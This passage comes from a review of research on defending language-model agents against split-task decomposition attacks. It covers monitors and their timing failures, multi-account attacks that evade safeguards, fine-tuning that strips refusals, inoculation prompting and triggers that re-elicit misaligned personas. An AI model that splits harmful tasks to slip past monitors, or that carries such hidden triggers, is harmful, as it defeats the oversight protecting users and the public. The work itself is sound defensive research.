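The content of the warning may not have mattered much on some models. Spotlighting, which doesn't mention split tasks, lowered the third-turn rate to 81.2% on Qwen and 83.0% on Mistral. Spotlighting had almost no effect on GPT-4.1, so the warning's content probably did help there. Li and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences may be due to chance. They also measured refusals only on attacks, so their results don't show how much legitimate work the warning would block.

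Telling the attacker exactly what the warning said lowered its third-turn success rate against GPT-4.1 from 86.7% to 79.5%. The attacker tried to argue around the warning instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step, and this gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

More specific advice stayed effective for longer. ToolShield, a method from *Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026), adds safety guidelines for an agent's particular tools to its context. Li and colleagues adapted it to draw lessons from earlier attacks in the same test environments. With this version, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 68.5% of the time after the first turn and 78.1% after the third. A developer whose product hasn't been attacked yet would have no such lessons to use.

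A warning may also work better if it arrives when the trouble starts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built a monitor called DART that follows the agent's hidden state through a session. After each new message or tool result it computes

A_t = (h_{t+1} − h₀) · u,

where h₀ is the hidden state after the system prompt alone, h_{t+1} is the latest hidden state, and u is a direction associated with harmful sessions. Small shifts in this direction add up, so a session can set off the alarm even if none of its steps would do so alone. DART then inserts a reminder that names the step that contributed most and tells the agent to refuse both that step and the wider task.

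On six open-weight models, ToolShield's permanent guidelines lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 55%, and DART lowered it to 25%. The share of harmless sessions that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 91% with ToolShield and to 85% with DART. DART detected every attack, so the remaining successes all came after an explicit warning. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small always refused after the warning, but Qwen3 32B still complied 53% of the time, even though the warning had pointed out the pattern.

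The test was easier than DecompBench in that the parts of its split tasks look more suspicious. Those tasks come from MT-AgentRisk, the benchmark released with ToolShield. In Kothamasu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 mini refused 24% of MT-AgentRisk's split tasks but only 6% of DecompBench's. Wang and colleagues also counted any final reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, without checking whether the agent had done any harm.

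Changing the prompt can also help a model that reviews the finished work. Steinberg and Gal had other models review the combined code from all three tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 21.6% of the exploitable changes with an ordinary reviewing prompt, but 3.0% when told to review as a security specialist looking for ways to attack the code. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 27.6% to 17.6%. These improvements may be exaggerated because Steinberg and Gal selected the tickets partly by testing them on reviewers with the ordinary prompt. Also, nobody revised the tickets to get past the security prompt.

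In each of these tests, the model could see either the earlier requests or their combined result. No published experiment seems to have tested a warning when the history is cleared, as it is in DecompBench. An agent might still notice something odd in a file left over from an earlier subtask, but a chatbot that receives each question in a new conversation would have nothing to connect the question to.

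## Why judging one request at a time cannot stop a split task

The agents in DecompBench refused few of the split tasks. For some split tasks, a smarter model or a better safety prompt cannot help much. A stateless safeguard judges each request without knowledge of the others, so it cannot tell an attacker from an ordinary user when both send the same request.

### The argument

Suppose an attacker building ransomware asks for a function that lists every file in a folder, and a programmer writing a backup tool asks for the same function in the same words. A safeguard that reads only the request has to treat them alike. If it decides partly at random, it refuses both with the same probability.

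The same holds for averages over many requests. Let g(x) be the probability that the safeguard refuses request x. Its refusal rates for attackers (H) and ordinary users (FA) are

H = Σ P_A(x)g(x) and FA = Σ P_U(x)g(x),

where P_A(x) is the share of attackers' requests that consist of x, and P_U(x) is the same share for ordinary users. If the shares are equal for every x, then H = FA whatever g is. A safety prompt, safety training and an external classifier are all ways of choosing g. So is letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

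If the rates are equal, discriminability, d′, is 0, and only the refusal criterion, c, can be adjusted. Lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals from about 29% to 38% for attackers and ordinary users alike. That change is roughly the gap Gupta and Tanwisuth measured between answering and refusing prompts. If 10 in 1,000 requests come from attackers, the stricter prompt stops about one more of them and turns away about 90 more requests from ordinary users, compared with 26 in the earlier example, where d′ was 2.4.

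If attackers' requests differ somewhat from ordinary ones, a safeguard can do better, but only up to a limit:

H − FA ≤ ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_U(x)|.

The right-hand side is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the two groups never send the same request. If it is 0.1, any safeguard that refuses 40% of attackers' requests must also refuse at least 30% of ordinary users' requests.

### A six-part task

Refusing at random does hinder an attacker, who needs every part of the task. If a safeguard independently blocks each attempt with probability b, and the attacker can try each of n parts up to R times, the whole task gets through with probability

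(1 − bᴿ)ⁿ.

A safeguard that blocks 1% of such requests lets a six-part task through about 94% of the time. With two tries per part, the task gets through over 99.9% of the time.

To stop half of all six-part tasks, the safeguard would have to block about 11% of these requests if the attacker had one try per part, 33% with two tries and 64% with five. It would refuse the same requests just as often when ordinary users sent them.

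Real decisions are not fully independent. If a safeguard always gives the same verdict on the same text, the attacker has to reword a blocked request, and the new wording may fail for the same reason. A safeguard that blocks every possible wording of one necessary part will stop the attacker no matter how many times they try, but it will also keep everyone else from getting that part.

### When the argument applies

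The argument depends on the task splitting into parts that ordinary people also ask for. If one necessary part has almost no innocent use, a model can stop the task by refusing that part, with little harm to anyone else.

It also assumes that attackers phrase the parts as ordinary users would. The automated attacks in published tests don't fully do this, because some of their requests still look suspicious. A more careful attacker could probably write requests that are harder to tell apart from ordinary ones.

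The attacker must need the strong model for at least some of the parts but be able to combine the answers without it. Finally, the safeguard must have no information except the current request. A provider can change this last condition by keeping a record of earlier requests or finding out who is asking.

### How much the answers give away

A provider could also answer everyone but make the answers less informative. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the limits of this approach. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary succeeds if the model produces a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. An inferential adversary succeeds by learning something forbidden from the model's answers, even if every answer is acceptable. In the paper's example, someone who wants to defraud elderly people asks how to express empathy and how to gain a person's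 trust.

They measure the inferential adversary's success by how much the answers increase its confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = p(a\*|h, q) × log[p(a\*|h, q) / p(a\*|q)],

where q is the forbidden question, a\* its correct answer, h the collected replies, and p the attacker's confidence. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 2.0 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

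Glukhov and colleagues tested this with 744 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that guard models had flagged as unsafe. They used small models to attack larger ones from 2024, with filters on both the inputs and the whole exchanges. Splitting the questions extracted more information than an automated jailbreak method did and set off the filters less often.

A partial refusal can leak information too. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split each of 600 harmful goals into five innocuous-looking questions and put them to eight models. GPT-5.2 refused 19% of the questions in part, more than any other model, but refused only 2% outright. Four AI judges still rated its combined answers as comparable to other models' in usefulness to an attacker. They rated DeepSeek's combined answers less useful; it had refused 11% of the questions outright.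 The judges often disagreed, so the ranking is uncertain.

Glukhov and colleagues consider a safeguard that limits the expected leakage to ε per answer. If the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes, the leakage from k answers can reach kε. To keep the total to at most 1 over 50 questions, the provider would have to limit each answer to 0.02. But the provider doesn't know k if it can't tell how many answers one person is collecting.

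They also prove a limit on how useful such a safeguard lets the model be. For any user's question,

usefulness ≤ ε + min(U + S),

where usefulness is the information the user gains. U is how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain for somebody who already knew the answer to a forbidden question. S is the information that moves an attacker towards harmless conclusions. The minimum covers every forbidden question and every attacker the safeguard must handle.

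For a question about sonnets, U is large and the limit hardly matters, because knowing how to start an electrical fire reveals nothing about poetry. An electrician's question about overloaded circuits overlaps much more with the forbidden knowledge. If U and S are both small, a safeguard that gives attackers almost no information must also give the electrician almost none.

The theorem gives an upper limit on usefulness, so it doesn't predict how much usefulness a real service would lose. It also counts only information as useful, whereas a programmer may want a model to write code they already understand. But it applies to any method of meeting the leakage limit, including rewriting answers, so it covers safeguards that the argument about refusals leaves out.

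### Memory that covers the whole task

A stateful safeguard can do much better if it has the right earlier requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts, some of which contained split tasks. The monitors that judged the agent's actions scored an AUC of 0.95 on the split tasks, or a d′ of about 2.3.

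The monitors did much worse at raising the alarm at the right time, and every one of them timed its alarms poorly on split tasks. An alarm counted as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would correctly identify the transcript as harmful but would come too late to keep the data from the attacker.

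If a user starts a new chat for each part, the monitor first has to find the related requests. Liao and colleagues built a defence that stores past requests, retrieves those most closely related to each new request and gives them all to a language model to judge whether they serve a harmful purpose.

Ordinary search tools look for similar subjects, so they can miss requests that belong to the same task. Questions about ticket security features, home printing and resale websites cover different subjects, but together they could help someone sell fake concert tickets. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to recognise requests that came from the same task.

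With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the defence flagged 52% of requests from harmful tasks when it retrieved one earlier request and 74% when it retrieved five. In both cases, about nine in ten flags were correct. When the researchers supplied five other requests from the same task, the judge still missed 23% of requests from harmful tasks, so perfect retrieval would not have solved the problem.

The share of correct flags would be far lower in ordinary traffic than in the test. If half the test requests came from harmful tasks, the defence wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. At that rate, in a service where 1 request in 1,000 came from a harmful task, only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

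The defence also depends on how many similar requests other people send. In a bank with 50,000 real user requests, the top search result came from the right task 96% of the time. Adding requests from 24 other tasks lowered this to 91%. Adding five requests per search that resembled the new request but came from other tasks lowered it to 77%. Liao and colleagues compared five search models with both additions. The models found a match from the right task for 51% to 62% of harmful requests and 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

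The defence is therefore most useful when few other people ask about similar things. The provider must also keep and search people's private chats. Liao and colleagues warn that attackers could evade the search by using several accounts, and they present the method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.

### Requests spread over many accounts

Some of the researchers who designed the per-user buffer of suspicious requests later built a monitor that works across accounts, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). A standard monitor first scores each request, then software groups the request with similar ones from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

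In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 66% of the attacks while refusing 1.5% of the harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. That rate still means refusing many harmless conversations, about 400 out of 27,200. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem, and that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

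*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no account information. It compares each request with all earlier ones and blocks the request if it seems to serve the same malicious purpose as an earlier one. On the researchers' own data, the defence interrupted 77% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

Neither test matched the harmless requests to the parts attackers needed. The cross-account monitor's harmless traffic, for example, came from ordinary coding and web tasks. A monitor can do well in such a test by recognising what attackers tend to ask for, but it may fail when ordinary users ask for the same things.

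### Who pools the answers

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The lead author also led the work on TwinGate. A third team studied agents becoming safer as they work.

A linkable group is the set of requests that a service can connect to each other, while an access coalition is whoever can combine the answers. An attacker with six accounts that the service cannot connect has six linkable groups but one access coalition.

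Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a three-part task. They may belong to one attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers working on separate projects. The requests, accounts and timing can be identical in both cases, so any safeguard that relies on them will make the same decisions, even if it remembers the service's entire history and understands each request perfectly. Checking draft answers or the model's hidden states doesn't help either, because the service computes them from the same requests.

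Sun and colleagues also calculated the cost of stopping these attacks by refusing requests. Suppose the safeguard can't tell which request for a part comes from the attacker. To be sure of blocking that request, it must block every request for the part. The cheapest strategy is to choose the part of each task that the fewest ordinary users want. If the attacker has only one try per part, the lowest attack success rate the safeguard can guarantee for every task is

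max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of ordinary requests it blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

The researchers built 91 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose. Commercial models refused these tasks when asked for them whole, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete them alone, but the protected service would answer each of the 365 parts they were split into. The researchers also produced 11,393 matched harmless requests for the same parts and ran code to check that the answers worked. By the formula, the service would have to refuse 17.5% of the matched requests to stop every task. If it refused 1%, about 94% of attacks would still succeed.

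The result is much better if ordinary users return through familiar accounts while the attacker uses new ones. A safeguard that blocks newcomers could then stop every task by refusing about 0.8% of matched requests. But this works only if the attacker can't try again. With a 1% limit on refusals, the attack would succeed 37% of the time with two tries per part and 92% of the time with 16.

Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical safeguards, including TwinGate and a version of the cross-account monitor. They set each one to refuse no more than 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, then tried it on new kinds of task without adjusting it further. The table shows four of these safeguards and two others that had information no real service would have.

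| Safeguard | Attack success, one try per part | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model that reads one request | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Record of which known task parts the service has supplied | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Model that compares requests with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Model that reads a running summary of related requests | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request supplies | 0% | 25.5% |
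| Perfect knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect knowledge of what each request supplied, the safeguard had to refuse a quarter of the matched requests to stop every task. With knowledge of who pooled the answers, it could stop every task without refusing any matched requests. TwinGate blocked no attacks at its chosen setting. On tasks similar to those used in training, the settings that met the limit on matched requests and had any effect blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

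When ordinary users often asked for the same parts, every safeguard that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first try and all of them within two. When there was only one matched request for each attack request, the best safeguard let 40% through on the first try and 84% within five. A safeguard may therefore slow attackers when few other people ask for the same things.

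Attackers can also learn which requests get through. In 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker that always presented its requests the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%. One that adjusted its approach, knowing only whether each request was allowed or blocked, reached 99.4%. The service can't learn in the same way, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an ordinary customer.

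The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Several safeguards relied on a model with only 2 billion parameters that could read at most four earlier requests, so a stronger judge would probably recognise more of the tasks. The researchers also rotated which of the matched requests belonged to the attacker, so wording alone couldn't identify the attacker. The experiments therefore show what happens when attackers and ordinary users are indistinguishable, but not how often this happens in real traffic.

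The rotation was still a sensible precaution. Before it, a simple classifier separated the original attack requests from the matched ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. The classifier relied on an opening that all the matched requests shared. When the researchers deleted that opening, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing.

### Evidence from outside the requests

The proof doesn't apply if a service has independent evidence of who will combine the answers, such as verified identity. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to ask some Claude users for government ID and, in some cases, a selfie. If a service could link every account to a real person, an attacker working alone would leave all six parts of a task in one history, where a monitor has a much better chance of recognising them. The service could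 also limit each person's retries. But several people could still each request one part and share the answers, and ID checks reduce users' privacy.

A service can also charge for new accounts or give full access only to accounts with a good record. This doesn't reveal who is pooling answers, but it makes retrying harder. Blocking newcomers worked well in Sun and colleagues' calculations until the attacker could try again, so even a modest obstacle to each attempt could help.

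A provider can sometimes also control what happens to the answers. If an agent runs code inside the provider's restricted environment, the provider can limit what the finished program does, even if each part looked harmless. This doesn't help when a chatbot gives someone text to copy and use elsewhere.

A system prompt can give the model evidence from outside the conversation. For example, a hospital could state in the prompt that only its pharmacists can log in. The model would then have a reason to answer a question about lethal doses that it might refuse in a public chatbot. This evidence is useful because the hospital checks who logs in. A user who types "I am a pharmacist" provides no such evidence, because an attacker can type it too.

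## How fine-tuning changes the effect of a safety prompt

A hospital that writes its own system prompt may also want to fine-tune the model on its records. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular job. It changes the model's weights, so it can change how the model responds to a system prompt even if nobody edits the prompt.

Suppose each training example has a system prompt s, a request xᵢ and a good answer yᵢ. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to maximise

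Σ log p(yᵢ | s, xᵢ),

where p is the probability the model gives to the answer when it sees that prompt and request. If s is the same in every example, the sum contains no term for any other prompt. A model that adopts the new behaviour under every prompt and a model that adopts it only under s can score equally well. The examples don't determine which of these the developer gets, and the result is often somewhere in between. Adding, removing or rewording the prompt after training is therefore a distribution shift, even if users go on sending the same requests.

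The fine-tuning examples also don't determine how safely the model behaves. A set of arithmetic problems, for example, doesn't show the model how to respond to a harmful request, with or without the safety prompt.

### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Developers usually keep the same prompt in fine-tuning and in use, because a mismatch can make the model lose what it has learned. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2, when fine-tuned on maths problems in one template and tested in another, solved 6% of them, compared with 15% before fine-tuning. But they also found that a mismatch can help with safety.

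The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now obsolete, on harmless data such as school maths problems, with and without the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2. Then they sent each model 400 direct harmful requests, again with and without the prompt. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rates.

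| Model and training data | Trained without prompt, used without | Trained without, used with | Trained with, used without | Trained with, used with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, maths | 11.0% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 22.8% | 4.5% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Llama 2, general instructions | 36.3% | 2.5% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 2, medical conversations | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

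Training without the safety prompt and adding it only at use gave the lowest rate in every row. This reduced maths performance only slightly. Llama 2 solved 30.0% of the problems this way, compared with 33.5% when it had the prompt during both training and use.

After training with the safety prompt, Llama 2 was less safe with the prompt than without it on all three datasets. This is probably because every training example followed the prompt with a request and an answer, never a refusal, so the model could learn to associate the prompt with answering. Training without the prompt leaves the prompt's original association with caution largely intact. In GPT-3.5, the prompt still helped after training, but much less. It cut the attack success rate from 27.3% to 0.8% before fine-tuning, but only from 36.3% to 27.0% afterwards.

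The mismatch between training and test prompts helps because most of the maths skill carried over to the new prompt, but little of the weakening of refusals did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models can combine a skill learned under one template with the safety constraints of another, but they say the mechanism is not well understood.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data also helped, though mainly against familiar kinds of request. With about 2,500 harmful requests and safe replies added, direct harmful requests succeeded at most a few percent of the time. The researchers then tried 100 requests that began like maths problems and ended by asking for something harmful. Llama 2 fine-tuned with the safety examples complied with 12% of these when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use. When the prompt was present only during use, it complied with 4% with the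 safety examples and 5% without them.

### Evidence from newer models

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect for chat templates in knowledge distillation, where a model learns to imitate another model's answers. When tested in chat format, models trained in that format complied with more harmful requests than models trained in a non-chat format: 39.8% versus 29.8% for Llama, 19.6% versus 14.3% for Gemma, and 30.8% versus 17.8% for Qwen.

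When tested in the non-chat format, the Gemma model trained in that format had weaker refusals than the one trained in chat format, as expected if refusals weaken most in the training format. The two Qwen models were about equal, and the Llama model trained in chat format was worse in both formats. These findings support the 2024 result only in part, because the expected pattern appeared only in Gemma and because templates contain no safety instructions.

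Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and its score on a maths test hardly changed.

The two results are compatible because the training taught different things. Lyu's examples taught the model to answer, so it was best to leave the safety prompt out of that training. Latif and colleagues rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Including the prompt made safe replies more common during training, so there were more of them to reward. The researchers wanted this behavior to carry over to conversations without the prompt, and it evidently did to some extent. It is unclear how much of the benefit still depended on the prompt,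 because the tests with and without it also used different requests and settings.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, a method two teams published in October 2025, deliberately uses a mismatch between the prompts in training and in deployment. When a dataset teaches something useful along with something unwanted, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes it when the model goes into use.

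Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. Telling a model during training that it was a malicious assistant also largely prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The model still learned to write insecure code.

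Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour more likely before training starts. The training loss for a choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that choice. If a model would reply in Spanish 1% of the time unprompted and 99% of the time when told to, the loss is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. When the loss is already that low, training puts little pressure on the model's general habits to change.

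The content of the prompt matters, so the effect doesn't come simply from the model tying what it learns to any fixed sentence. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on code that cheated its tests. Unrelated instructions, such as one about the programming language, worked much worse than instructions to cheat.

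That doesn't answer the objection, because a fixed prompt can both make the unwanted behaviour unsurprising and become a cue for everything the model learned, including the useful part. Researchers who then remove the prompt and find less bad behaviour will attribute all of the reduction to inoculation, even if losing the cue caused some of it. One check is to train with thousands of rewordings of the prompt, so that no fixed wording can serve as the cue. This often brings back some of the wanted behaviour, which suggests that tying it to the cue had suppressed it, but the unwanted behaviour often returns too.

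Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, offer a partial solution. They took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted behaviour, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this preserved more of the wanted behaviour and allowed less of the unwanted behaviour. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts also contributed. The method depends on accurate labelling, because mislabelling bad examples as good ones substantially increased the unwanted behaviour.

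### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If training confines a behaviour to a certain prompt, anyone who finds a similar prompt can still produce it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those examples, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Using the same instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%.

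Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. That is a problem for safety prompts, because a prohibition usually names what it prohibits. Results varied a lot between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Training models on answers they had written themselves sometimes reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

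A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will have this effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. Across many other prompts, the rate correlated more strongly with how closely the model's hidden state resembled its state during training (0.89) than with how closely the prompt's text resembled the training prompt (0.67). This is only a correlation, but it suggests a developer can't reliably spot a risky prompt by reading it.

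Ordinary system prompts can also trigger misaligned answers in a fine-tuned model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model seemed well behaved in the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them to be formatted as a Python string. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model without its real system prompt could miss this problem.

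### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

People who fine-tune a model may also want to remove its refusals. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single request, for an alarming fake news article, was enough to remove refusals from 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The training rewarded replies that carried out the request directly and in detail. Although the request mentioned no violence or crime, GPT-OSS 20B, the model for which Microsoft shows detailed results, complied with harmful requests more often in every category of a broad safety test. Conventional training on examples also needs little data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples caused widespread failures on three benchmarks.

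Harmless data can have the same effect if they teach the model to stop refusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, a different team from the one that built DART, added alarming keywords to harmless requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would refuse them. They then trained it to give the ordinary helpful answers. Where the keywords stood made an enormous difference:

| Four keywords added | Harmless requests refused before training | Attack success rate after training |
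|---|---|---|
| At the end of the request | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered through the request | 91% | 69% |

When the keywords were always at the end, the model could learn to ignore that part of the text and otherwise refuse as before. It could not do this when the keywords were scattered, and it became less likely to refuse in general. A single scattered keyword caused few refusals before training, and training on those examples did little damage. Wang and colleagues ran each condition once and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so only the large differences are reliable.

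A company may have good reason to train its model to answer requests it wrongly refused, but this also teaches the model to replace refusals with answers. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI included such requests in IH-Challenge without making the model less robust, but they trained it on real conflicts between instructions at the same time.

Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe, depending on the method and the model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that two methods that add small trainable parts to a model improved safety in about half of the categories tested, while two methods that train an artificial prompt usually reduced it. Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories, and Llama changed little. The original safety training also matters. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary safety training with training by a teacher model that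 had learned about safety from the start. Later training on school maths raised a small model's average attack success rate by 11.6 points if it had received ordinary safety training, and by 5.0 points if it had been trained by the teacher.

### Whether a safety prompt restores what was lost

A safety prompt can restore much of the safety lost in fine-tuning if the training data were harmless and didn't include the prompt. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, training on general instructions raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 2.8% to 36.3% without a safety prompt, and adding the prompt lowered it to 2.5%. After maths training, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 27.3% to 22.8% without the prompt but rose from 0.8% to 4.5% with it. Testing only without the prompt would have suggested that the model was slightly safer, even though the prompt had become less effective.

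If a model was fine-tuned with a safety prompt, rewording the prompt may not help. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned with Meta's safety prompt were also noticeably less safe with two other safety prompts. Showing the model an example of a refusal before the user's request worked much better, reducing Llama 2's rate of unsafe responses from 18.1% to 1.6%.

A prompt also does less when the training data demonstrate the bad behaviour itself. Wichers and colleagues followed Lyu's method of adding a corrective instruction only at use, testing it on newer models including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. The best of seven such instructions made a model trained to agree with users about maths only slightly less sycophantic. Inoculation generally worked better in their experiments, but it has its own weakness with harmful data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour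 often fail to produce it, perhaps because the model refuses. Microsoft does not report testing whether a safety prompt would restore refusals in its 15 models.

These differences make sense if fine-tuning on harmless data mostly makes a model readier to answer. A safety prompt mostly makes it readier to refuse, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. If fine-tuning had also made the model worse at recognising harm, a prompt could restore the refusals only by making the model refuse more harmless requests too. Lyu and colleagues didn't test the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so their figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

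A provider can also use fine-tuning to make a prompt restore refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BackdoorAlign, in which a company that fine-tunes models for customers adds a few safety examples to each customer's data, all starting with the same secret string of 150 random tokens. The model learns to associate the string with safe answers, and the company then adds the string to the start of every request when the model is in use. Eleven examples were enough to restore safety almost to its original level. The method depends on the provider controlling the prompt, so it fails if someone else has the weights and can leave the string out.

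None of these experiments tested a rule like the office assistant's ban on outside email. If the company trains the assistant on a year of sent mail with the ban in every system prompt, each message to a client will teach the model to ignore the ban. Leaving the ban out of training avoids this but still trains the model to write to outsiders. It may be safer to remove those messages and add examples in which the ban is present and the assistant declines to email outsiders, much as Mu and colleagues did for other prompt rules.

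## Safety training under the same tests

Safety rules trained into a model stay in its weights, whereas prompt text can drop out of a long session. When compaction deleted rules in Chen's experiment, violations rose far less for norms that models had already learned in training than for company-specific rules. However, models learn to refuse from a limited set of examples, so trained refusals can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers beat both trained and prompt-based defences, and the agents in DecompBench completed the split tasks despite their usual safety training.

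To compare a prompt with training fairly, researchers need to give the same model the same rules, through a prompt in one version and through training in the other, and run the same tests on both. Most studies of trained refusals never vary the prompt, so they show how well the training holds up but not whether a prompt would do better.

### Kinds of harm that were rare in training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested trained refusals on kinds of harm that seldom appeared in the training data. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that had been altered to no longer refuse requests, so any safety they measured would come from their own training. They trained these models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies.

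The replies came from two public datasets, and the researchers had to discard most of them. In one dataset, 82% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. In the other, 87% of the rejected replies were safe but less helpful. Training on the raw data would often have rewarded harmful answers. Mistakes are much harder to spot in tens of thousands of training examples than in a safety prompt, which a developer can read before using it.

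The researchers then tested the models on three public collections of harmful requests. The kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training requests together made up 14% of the training requests but 39% of the test requests. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training requests and 11.8% of the test requests.

Before training, the models gave harmful replies to about 85% of the test requests on average. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 23.5%, which means much of what the models learned carried over. But they still gave harmful replies to 29.7% of requests about the rare kinds of harm, compared with 16.5% for the common kinds.

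Kumar and colleagues improved on this by training with easy examples first. They measured how easy each example was by comparing the untrained model's own reply with the safe and unsafe replies in the dataset:

m = cos(e_own, e_safe) − cos(e_own, e_unsafe),

where e is a list of numbers representing the content of a reply, and cos is the cosine similarity between two such lists. A high m means the model was already close to the safe reply. They sorted the examples by m and trained in three stages. Within each stage, the software gradually added harder examples, and the share available at step t of T was

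√[(1 − a²)t/T + a²],

where a is the share available at the start. If a is close to zero, about 71% of the examples are available halfway through the stage.

This method, which also updated DPO's reference model after each stage, reduced harmful replies to 7.5% for rare kinds of harm and 4.4% for common ones. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so harmful replies remained about 1.7 times as common for the rare kinds. The researchers stress that the improvement was largest where training examples were scarcest, which is true in percentage points but not proportionally. Refusals of harmless requests in XSTest stayed close to zero.

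The models, training data and tests were matched, so the comparison is good evidence about the training method. It doesn't include a safety prompt. A prompt might be especially useful against rare kinds of harm, since a developer can name a specific harm in a single line, but someone would have to test that.

### Several questions in one message

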